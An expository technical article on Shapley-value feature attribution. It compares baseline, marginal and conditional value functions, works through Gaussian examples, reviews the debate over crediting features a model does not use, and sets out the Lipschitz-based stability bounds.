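# Conditional-distribution assumptions in Shapley-based feature attribution

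## How Shapley attribution handles missing features

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's prediction for a particular input by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income and existing debt to estimate a 30 per cent probability of default, against an average of 10 per cent over all applicants. The attributions divide the extra 20 percentage points between income and debt. Shapley-based attribution divides them using a formula from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). The best-known version for machine learning is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017.

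The Shapley formula compares predictions made when different subsets of the features are known. A trained model does not accept partial inputs, so every Shapley method has to fill in the unknown features, and each way of doing so relies on assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

### The Shapley formula

The model is $f$, its input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the set of features is $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$. For a subset $S$ of $D$, the observed features $x_S$ keep their values and the remaining features $x_{\bar S}$ are unobserved. A value function $v$ assigns each subset $S$ a number $v(S)$, the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

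Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which employees come to work. Employee $i$ raises the profit by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, but the size of the rise depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is a weighted average over all the groups that $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

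Each weight is the probability that, when the features are added one at a time in random order, the members of $S$ are the ones added before $i$. Of the $d!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ begin with the members of $S$, continue with $i$ and finish with the remaining features. The attribution $\phi_i$ is therefore the expected change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ is added first, 1/6 for each of the two features that could be the only one before it, and 1/3 when $i$ is added last.

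With two features there are only two orders, and the sum is short enough to do by hand. Let the bank's value function be 10 with nothing known, 14 with income alone, 18 with debt alone and 30 with both. Then

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(14-10) + \tfrac12(30-18) = 8, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(18-10) + \tfrac12(30-14) = 12.$$

Income is worth 4 points if it arrives first and 12 if it arrives second, and the formula splits the difference. The two attributions add up to the 20 points that needed explaining. That is no accident, since the Shapley value has these properties for any $v$:

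- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero.

The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and linearity (the attributions for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate attributions). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the reason. It considers the game in which $v(S)$ equals 1 if $S$ contains a fixed group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions.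 A nonzero $v(\emptyset)$ doesn't affect the result, because the formula uses only differences of $v$.

This uniqueness result is often the main argument for Shapley attribution, but it only determines the attributions for a given $v$, and doesn't determine which $v$ to use for a given model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, stress that published methods apply the same formula to different value functions and get very different attributions, and that the properties above hold for $v$ but don't necessarily carry over to $f$. For example, a null player is a feature that never changes $v$, which need not be the same as a feature the model ignores. *Null importance* (2026) makes the more general point that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function.

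### Why the model does not supply v(S)

The bank example used the values 14 and 18 without explaining where they came from. The model computes a default probability from an income and a debt, so it has no output for an income alone.

A model $f$ takes complete inputs, but the Shapley formula requires what *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls a subset function. This function takes an input and a subset $S$ of the features, and its output doesn't depend on the entries outside $S$. If it also agrees with $f$ when $S$ is the full feature set $D$, it is a subset extension of $f$. Any model has many subset extensions, and the model's weights and training data don't determine which one to use.

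A survey of 26 explanation methods found many conventions for handling missing features. Some methods set unobserved features to zero or a default value, and others draw replacements from one of several distributions. A few blur the unobserved part of an image, which does not strictly remove it, because large shapes such as mountains survive the blur and the output still depends on the supposedly removed pixels. Another approach trains a separate model for every subset of features, but this requires $2^d$ models, and their predictions for partial inputs do not come from the model $f$ being explained.

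Most Shapley methods keep the single model and average over possible values of whatever is unobserved. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common form as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S},$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution for the unobserved features. In practice one draws values from $q$, places them beside the observed values, runs the model on each completed input and takes the mean. The distribution $q$ may put all its weight on one fixed value, it may be the unobserved features' own distribution (the marginal choice), or it may be their distribution given $x_S$ (the conditional choice).

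When every feature is observed, there is nothing to average, so $v(D) = f(x)$ under any $q$. When none is observed, the marginal and conditional choices coincide, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's mean prediction. By efficiency, the attributions therefore sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)$ under both choices, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) states for the conditional case. In the bank example, this total is 20 points either way. Choosing between the marginal and conditional $q$ affects only the other $2^d - 2$ values, and so how the total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution, which seems right, since everything after it is arithmetic.

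### Removal with a fixed baseline

The simplest $q$ puts all its probability on a single reference input $b$, called the baseline. The integral disappears and

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

Each subset now requires one run of the model, whereas an average may require thousands, but someone has to choose the baseline $b$. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ to show how much the attributions can depend on this choice. The table shows the Shapley calculation for two baselines.

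| Observed features | Input and value, $b = (0,0)$ | Input and value, $b = (1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $f(0,0) = 0$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ |
| $x_1$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ |
| $x_2$ | $f(0,1) = 0$ | $f(1,1) = 1$ |
| both | $f(1,1) = 1$ | $f(1,1) = 1$ |
| Attributions $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

Neither answer is a mistake. Under the second baseline $x_1$ already has its final value, so changing $x_2$ accounts for the whole prediction.

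The same dependence is easier to see in linear models. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, then adding feature $i$ to any subset raises $v$ by $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$, and since the weights sum to one, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - b_i)$. Chen and colleagues apply an all-zeros baseline to a linear model of height, weight and gender. If the data code a man as 0, the attribution to gender for a male subject is 0. If the data code a man as 1, with the coefficients adjusted to keep every prediction the same, the attribution is −10, because zero now represents a woman.

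Using the feature means as the baseline fixes this example, because recoding flips the sign of both $\beta_i$ and $x_i - b_i$. But the mean of a binary gender variable falls between the two codes, at a value that never occurs in the training data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, so zero, mean and median baselines can lead to quite different attributions. This is the usual reason for averaging over a distribution of replacement values instead, which raises questions about dependence between features.

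### Lipschitz constants, support and Gaussian conditioning

The answers to those questions rest on a small amount of mathematics. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

so that $L$ caps how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. For a logistic model, $f(x) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta^\top x)$ with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the constant is easy to find. The slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is largest at $t = 0$, where it equals 1/4. A step of length $\delta$ in $x$ changes $\beta^\top x$ by at most $\lVert\beta\rVert_2\,\delta$. Hence

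$$L = \frac{\lVert \beta \rVert_2}{4}.$$

One of the classifiers in Lin and colleagues' experiments has coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, whose norm is $\sqrt{35} \approx 5.92$, so $L \approx 1.48$. Moving its input by 0.1 can therefore change the predicted probability by at most 0.148. Bounds based on $L$ tend to be loose because they assume the worst case. Where the model predicts 0.99, for example, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.0099, roughly 1/25 of its maximum. Most neural networks have a finite $L$, although it is hard to compute for a large network. Decision trees have no finite $L$ because their output jumps at each split.

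The support of a distribution is the region where its probability lies. For two independent Gaussian features, the support is the whole plane, but if one feature is an exact copy of the other, it shrinks to the line $x_2 = x_1$. The model $f$ returns a number everywhere, while the training data constrain it only on or near the support. In Sarpong and Commey's example, if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the table above never occur, so the attributions depend partly on the model's behaviour at points where nobody has checked it.

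Gaussian features are the standard test case because their conditional distributions have an exact formula. Take two standardized features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. One can write $X_2 = \rho X_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $X_1$; the variance of the right-hand side is $\rho^2 + 1 - \rho^2 = 1$ and its correlation with $X_1$ is $\rho$, as required. Fixing $X_1 = x_1$ leaves only $Z$ random, so

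$$X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1 \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\bigl(\rho x_1,\; 1 - \rho^2\bigr).$$

When $\rho = 0.8$, observing $x_1 = 2$ changes the second feature's mean from 0 to 1.6 and its variance from 1 to 0.36.

For any number of features, split the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into blocks for $S$ and $\bar S$. The unobserved features given $x_S$ are again Gaussian, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give their mean and covariance as

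$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + A\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - A\,\Sigma_{S \bar S},$$

where $A = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ holds the coefficients of a linear regression of the unobserved features on the observed ones. The formula requires $\Sigma_{SS}$ to have an inverse, which fails when one observed feature is an exact linear combination of others. As an example, take three standardized features in which every pair has correlation $\rho$, a design that Aas and colleagues use in their simulations. Given the first two, the third has mean $\rho(x_1 + x_2)/(1+\rho)$ and variance $1 - 2\rho^2/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.8$ the variance is about 0.29, down from 0.36 with a single observed feature, so the second observation adds rather little to the first.

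In both versions, the conditional mean depends linearly on the observed values $x_S$, and the conditional covariance does not depend on them. Changing $x_S$ therefore shifts the conditional distribution without changing its shape, which is seldom true of real data.

### What v(S) requires

When $v(S)$ is an average over the conditional distribution given $x_S$, it is defined only where the data put some probability near $x_S$, so Lin and colleagues assume that every input they explain lies in the support. A baseline or marginal $q$ always exists, but using one requires $f$ to return meaningful outputs for combinations of values that may never occur together.

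Explanations are stable if two nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical ones. If $q$ does not depend on the observed values, a finite $L$ is enough for stability. If $q$ depends on $x_S$, one must also limit how fast it changes with $x_S$, as measured by a distance such as total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event). Strong correlation makes this difficult. At $\rho = 0.99$, the conditional standard deviation of $X_2$ is about 0.14, and changing $x_1$ by 0.5 shifts the conditional mean by three and a half standard deviations, so the two distributions overlap little. At $\rho = 0.5$, the same change shifts the mean by less than a third of a standard deviation.

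Finally, $v(S)$ has to be estimable from a finite data set. Aas and colleagues observe that the conditional distribution is seldom known, and *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) adopts the marginal convention, noting that the conditional one would require estimates of high-dimensional conditional distributions. The obvious estimate is the mean prediction over all data points that match $x_S$, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it fails when every feature value of the input is unique in the data, as is typical of continuous measurements. No other data point then matches the input on even one feature, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every nonempty $S$. The first feature added receives the entire difference between $f(x)$ and the mean prediction, and the others receive nothing. After averaging over orders, all $d$ features receive equal attributions,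 regardless of how the model uses them. In their test on records of 442 diabetes patients, a tiny amount of noise in the data was enough to produce this result, even though the linear model used only three of its ten features.

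## How the marginal and conditional value functions differ

The marginal value function draws the unobserved features from their own distribution, and the conditional one draws them from their distribution given $x_S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call them interventional and observational instead.

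Suppose a bank wants to compute $v(\{\text{income}\})$ for an applicant who earns 30,000 a year. The conditional version is the average of the model's predictions over applicants who also earn 30,000. The marginal version takes every applicant on file, changes the income to 30,000 and averages the predictions for the edited records. Some of those records combine an income of 30,000 with a debt larger than any lender would have allowed at that income.

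The marginal version takes all the unobserved values together from one person's record, so it ignores only the dependence between observed and unobserved features. Drawing every feature separately would also ignore the dependence among the unobserved ones, which gives a third value function. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the model $f = x_1x_2$ and two binary features that are always equal and are 1 with probability 1/2. The mean prediction is 1/2 over the real data but 1/4 if one draws the features separately, so the attributions at $(1,1)$ sum to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

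### When the two agree

If the features are independent, conditioning on the observed features does not change the distribution of the others, $X_{\bar S}$. The two value functions are then equal for every $S$, and so are the attributions. The value functions agree for every model only if the features are independent, because agreement for every bounded $f$ requires the conditional and marginal distributions of $X_{\bar S}$ to be the same. For a single model, they can agree under weaker conditions.

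The marginal and conditional value functions can differ even when features are uncorrelated. Let $X_1$ be a standard Gaussian variable and let $X_2 = (X_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$, which has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $X_1$. For the model $f = x_2$, the marginal version gives feature 1 zero attribution, while the conditional version gives it half the prediction because $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly. For jointly Gaussian features, zero correlation implies independence, which makes them convenient for testing but can make a method look slightly better than it would on other data.

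### A linear model with two Gaussian features

Take $f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where the features are standardized and Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. Both versions start from the mean prediction, 0, and end at $f(x)$, so only the values with one observed feature can differ. The marginal version replaces the unobserved feature by its mean, which is 0. The conditional version replaces it by its conditional mean, which is $\rho$ times the observed feature. Hence

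$$v_{\text{marg}}(\{1\}) = b_1x_1, \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(\{1\}) = b_1x_1 + \rho b_2x_1,$$

and similarly for feature 2. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal attributions of $b_1x_1$ and $b_2x_2$. The conditional attribution of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1 + \rho b_2x_1\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1 - \rho b_1x_2\bigr) = b_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2\bigr),$$

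and feature 2 receives $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives this formula and finds the correction difficult to interpret, but it has a fairly simple reading. The quantity $\rho b_2x_1$ is the part of feature 2's contribution that is predictable from feature 1, and feature 1 receives half of it. Feature 1 also gives up half of the part of its own contribution that is predictable from feature 2. Rozenfeld makes assumptions only about the means, variances and correlation, but the formula also requires linear conditional means, which Gaussian features have.

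With $b = (2, 0)$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the model ignores feature 2 and predicts 2.

| Observed features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| Attributions $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(1.2, 0.8)$ |

Observing $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8, and the model doubles $x_1$, so the expected prediction rises to 1.6. The conditional version therefore credits feature 2 with 40 per cent of the prediction even though its coefficient is zero. At $x = (1, -1)$ the prediction is still 2, but the conditional attributions are $(2.8, -0.8)$, as if the unused feature lowered the prediction.

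The pattern holds for linear models with any number of features. The marginal attribution is $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $b_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its mean, so a zero coefficient always gives a zero attribution. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that the conditional attribution can be nonzero even when the coefficient is zero, unless the feature is independent of the rest.

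### What each version needs in order to exist

A marginal value exists if the model has a finite average over the edited inputs. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) require that, for every $S$, $f$ has a finite mean absolute value when $x_S$ comes from one data point and the remaining features from another. Predicted probabilities always meet this condition because they are bounded. An unbounded model can fail it even if its average over the data is finite. One example is $f = \exp\bigl((x_1 - x_2)^2\bigr)$ with $\rho = 0.8$. The two features are usually close together in real data points, and the mean prediction is about 2.2. But if $x_1$ is fixed and $x_2$ is drawn from its own distribution, the average is infinite.

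Such models are rare. A more common problem is that the edited inputs may be impossible. In Rozenfeld's example, the features are age and possession of a driver's licence, and the marginal version of $v(\{\text{age}\})$ for a child includes predictions for children who hold licences. Inputs like this are common when features are Gaussian and correlated. At $\rho = 0.8$ and $x_1 = 2$, about 95 per cent of real data points have $x_2$ between 0.4 and 2.8, but about two thirds of the marginal draws fall outside that range. At $\rho = 0.99$, 97 per cent of the draws fall outside the corresponding range.

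The conditional version avoids these inputs but has a difficulty of its own. A continuous feature takes any exact value with probability zero, so the elementary formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Probability theory instead defines the conditional expectation as a function $g(x_S)$ that gives the right average over every region $A$ of observed values:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X_S)\,\mathbf{1}\{X_S \in A\}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{X_S \in A\}\bigr].$$

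Changing $g$ at a single point affects neither side. In the example above, the usual choice for $S = \{2\}$ is $g(x_2) = 1.6x_2$. A function that equals $1.6x_2$ everywhere except at $x_2 = 1$, where it equals 100, also satisfies the definition, but it would change the attributions at $(1, 1)$ from $(1.2, 0.8)$ to $(-48, 50)$.

For this reason, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues guarantee the conditional value only for almost every $x$, meaning all inputs outside some set of probability zero, which is awkward for explaining a single prediction. The usual remedy, often unstated, is to require $g$ to be continuous. Any two continuous functions that satisfy the definition agree everywhere on the support of $X_S$, so continuity fixes the value there if a continuous choice exists. The Gaussian formula is the continuous choice. Nothing fixes the value outside the support. If all the observed features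 are discrete and the combination $x_S$ has positive probability, $v(S)$ is an ordinary average and the problem doesn't arise.

Papers that use the conditional version usually treat this only briefly. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) assumes a well-defined conditional distribution for every subset. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) specifies regular conditional probabilities, which give a proper probability distribution for each value of $x_S$. These exist for real-valued features, but one can still change them on a set of probability zero, so they don't determine the value at a given input either.

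### The dispute over unused features

The best-known objection to the conditional version is that it credits features the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal. At $(1, 1)$ the prediction exceeds its mean by 1/2. The marginal version gives all of this to feature 1, and the conditional version gives each feature 1/4.

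Sundararajan and Najmi formalize the objection as the Dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature that never affects $f$. In their diabetes model, the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the seven features the model did not use. They worry that a nonzero attribution could persuade a fairness auditor that a model uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

This is consistent with Shapley's null-player property, because feature 2 in the table above does change $v_{\text{cond}}$. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, separate requirements on $v$ from "functional axioms", which concern the model itself. The marginal version satisfies Dummy because changing a feature that $f$ ignores leaves every prediction unchanged. However, a marginal attribution of zero does not imply that $f$ ignores the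 feature. In a linear model, a feature with a large coefficient has a marginal attribution of zero whenever its value equals its mean, and in nonlinear models positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Sundararajan and Najmi also show that a conditional attribution can move in the wrong direction. Their model is $f = 100x + y$, and the data contain the points $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with equal probability. Changing the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the prediction by 1, but the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so an observer who sees $y = 0$ can infer that the prediction is high. The attributions reasonably describe what can be inferred from $y$, but they are odd as a description of the function.

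Their claim that the conditional version violates linearity is weaker. They explain $f_1 = y^2$ using only $y$ and $f_2 = x$ using only $x$, but explain the sum using both features. At their input $(5, 5)$, $y$ receives 22.5 from $f_1$ and nothing from $f_2$, but about 13.25 from the sum. If all three explanations use both features, $y$ receives 11.25 from $f_1$ and 2 from $f_2$, which add up to its value for the sum. Conditional expectation is linear in $f$, so the discrepancy comes from changing the list of features.

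Defenders of the conditional version accept that it credits features the model doesn't use, and they think this can be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the other features. The authors argue that this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find such proxies.

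Sundararajan and Najmi regard a nonzero conditional attribution to a feature the model doesn't use as a false alarm, but it could alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. Which interpretation applies depends on whether the auditor is asking if the model uses the feature or if its predictions vary with the feature. A nonzero conditional attribution is evidence only that the predictions vary with the feature.

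The survey example also shows that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists for explanation. Adding body mass index lowered the relative importance of the features the model did use. In the two-feature example, feature 1 receives 2 when it is the only feature listed and 1.2 when feature 2 is added. If the list also included $k$ exact copies of feature 1, feature 1 would receive $2/(k+1)$. Someone could therefore make a feature look unimportant without changing the model, which seems to me a serious drawback in an audit.

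### Interventions and impossible inputs

Janzing and colleagues also offer a positive argument for the marginal version, based on Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish those inputs from the real features of the person or object. Setting some inputs by hand, written $do(X_S = x_S)$, leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution. The expected output is then

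$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. The argument needs no knowledge of how the real features cause one another. *Shapley Sets* (2023) nevertheless lists the need for a causal structure as a drawback of interventional attributions. The disagreement comes from two meanings of "intervention". Typing a higher income into the bank's form changes one input, but actually raising someone's income may also change their debt, and predicting that does require a causal model of the world.

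Their experiments add little to the argument. They computed both kinds of attribution for linear models with 3 and 10 Gaussian features, and for models built from smartphone sensor data, and measured the errors against $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The marginal version had smaller errors, but for a linear model that target is the marginal attribution by definition, so even a perfectly computed conditional version would have "errors".

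The case for the conditional version starts with the marginal version's use of impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas and colleagues object to evaluating models at points the data never reach, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. Frye and colleagues, who developed Shapley values that stay close to the data, raise the same objection. For example, a linear model with $b = (10, -9)$, $\rho = 0.99$ and $x = (1, 1)$ predicts 1. The marginal attributions are $(10, -9)$, while the conditional ones are about $(0.6, 0.4)$. The marginal attributions correctly describe two large coefficients that nearly cancel, but they are a poor guide to how predictions vary among real cases, in which the two features almost always move together.

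Rozenfeld replies that impossible inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, and that one can often at least partly remedy it. This is fair if the goal is to describe the function $f$, including its behaviour where nobody will use it, but less convincing if the goal is to explain predictions for real people. Because marginal attributions depend on untested inputs, they can also differ between two models that make the same predictions on all real data, as Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) show in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*.

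### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend the marginal version for attributions that should be "true to the model" and the conditional version for attributions that should be "true to the data".

Their simulation uses the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, standardized Gaussian features and the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The marginal attributions are always $(1, 2, 3)$. The table gives the exact conditional attributions at $\rho = 0.8$, which follow from the Gaussian conditional means.

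| Correlated features | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 only | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| every pair | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

Correlation between features evens out the credit they receive, and it also slows down estimating the attributions from a random sample of subsets. When features are independent, adding a given feature changes $v$ by the same amount for every subset, so the estimate is exact from the first sample. When they are correlated, the change varies between subsets, and Chen and colleagues found that estimates converged more slowly as correlation increased.

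When only features 2 and 3 are correlated, their attributions sum to 5 under both value functions. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that the two value functions give the same total for each group of features if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of one function per group. Reporting totals for correlated groups is therefore one way to avoid choosing between the value functions, though it gives less detail.

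The credit example used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default far more than the conditional one. This was nearly guaranteed because the log odds are linear in the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its marginal attribution on that scale. The test shows which inputs move the model, but not what an applicant could achieve by changing their circumstances. Still, lenders often need to explain the model itself. US rules require them to give reasons for rejecting an application, and Kotsiopoulos and colleagues say they use the marginal version because understanding model structure is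 important in financial regulation.

For the biology example, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed expression of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once with each value function. Both rankings beat chance, but the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list. This is likely because, when the Lasso drops one of the 40 in favour of a correlated gene, the dropped gene has a marginal attribution of zero but still receives some conditional attribution. Genes that merely correlate with one of the 40 also receive conditional attribution, so the conditional ranking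 is better suited to choosing genes for laboratory tests than to establishing causes.

Replacing the Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, achieved much the same effect. With marginal attributions, Elastic Net recovered more true genes than the Lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This weakens the practical case for the conditional version even in the setting that suits it best, at least for linear models. Chen and colleagues consider the marginal version the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

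### The causal analysis of 2024 and current usage

Rozenfeld rejects the view that the choice between the two versions should depend on purpose, and argues that the conditional version is unsound. The argument uses causal Shapley values, which only use feature orders that match a known causal structure. If feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 1 always comes first, and the attributions in the running example are $(2, 0)$. If feature 2 causes feature 1, they are $(0.4, 1.6)$. The average is $(1.2, 0.8)$, which is the conditional attribution. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions, and that nobody should use it with correlated features.

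The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. With two features, the Shapley formula averages over both orders, and one can read each as the order in which an observer learns the feature values. The 0.8 then measures how much feature 2 helps to predict the model's output and implies nothing about causes. Rozenfeld's argument does show that a conditional attribution should not be read as the effect of changing a feature, though many users are likely to read it that way.

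Papers published in 2026 do not share a convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common. Both cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which gives some support to each description. As Janzing and colleagues explain, it defined $v(S)$ by a conditional expectation and then approximated that by the marginal one, assuming independent features. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) favours a third option, asymmetric Shapley values, which use only some orders of the features.

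Sarpong and Commey base the choice of value function on the question being asked. They recommend the marginal version for debugging a model and studying its mechanism, and the conditional version for measuring predictive importance under the observed data distribution. They also ask authors to state which one they used. A reader who sees only the label "SHAP values" cannot tell whether a value of 0.8 for feature 2 reflects a coefficient in the model or a correlation in the data.

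## The smoothness assumption and the stability it guarantees

Nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical explanations if the attribution method is stable, meaning that some finite constant $C$ satisfies

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \le C\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

Sarpong and Commey list this property among the axioms for attribution methods and note that it is strictly stronger than continuity. A continuous attribution cannot jump, but it can still change arbitrarily fast.

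Lin and colleagues find a value of $C$ in two steps. They first bound how fast $v_x(S)$, the value of the subset $S$ at the input $x$, changes with $x$ for each $S$. They then carry that bound through the Shapley formula. The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the first step.

### The marginal version inherits the model's constant

With a baseline or the marginal distribution, $q$ does not depend on the observed values, so the same replacement values $u$ serve for both $x$ and $x'$. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

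$$|v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S)| \le \int |f(x_S, u) - f(x'_S, u)|\, q(u)\, du \le L\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2.$$

The completed inputs $(x_S, u)$ and $(x'_S, u)$ differ only in their observed entries, so the distance between them is $\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2$ for every $u$. Each prediction changes by at most $L$ times that distance, and so does their average. Lin and colleagues state this bound as Lemma 1.

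The proof applies $L$ to every completed input, including impossible combinations of income and debt. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that $L$ holds over the whole input space, even where there are no data. They consider this a mild assumption for neural networks.

### Total variation distance

In the conditional version, changing $x_S$ also changes the distribution of the unobserved features. Total variation distance measures that change. For two distributions $P$ and $P'$ with densities $p$ and $p'$, it is

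$$d_{TV}(P, P') = \sup_A |P(A) - P'(A)| = \frac12 \int |p(u) - p'(u)|\, du.$$

The difference is largest when $A$ is the region where $p$ exceeds $p'$. Both densities integrate to 1, so the excess of $p$ over $p'$ in that region equals the excess of $p'$ over $p$ elsewhere. The integral includes both, which is why it is multiplied by one half. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

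Suppose that among applicants who earn 30,000, 50 per cent have low debt, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, and that among those who earn 31,000 the shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The shares differ by 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two debt distributions is half the sum, 0.1. The event "low debt" achieves this distance, because its probability is 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

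The distance limits how far an average can move. If $|g(u)| \le B$ for all $u$, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P\, g - \mathbb{E}_{P'}\, g\bigr| \le B \int |p(u) - p'(u)|\, du = 2B\, d_{TV}(P, P').$$

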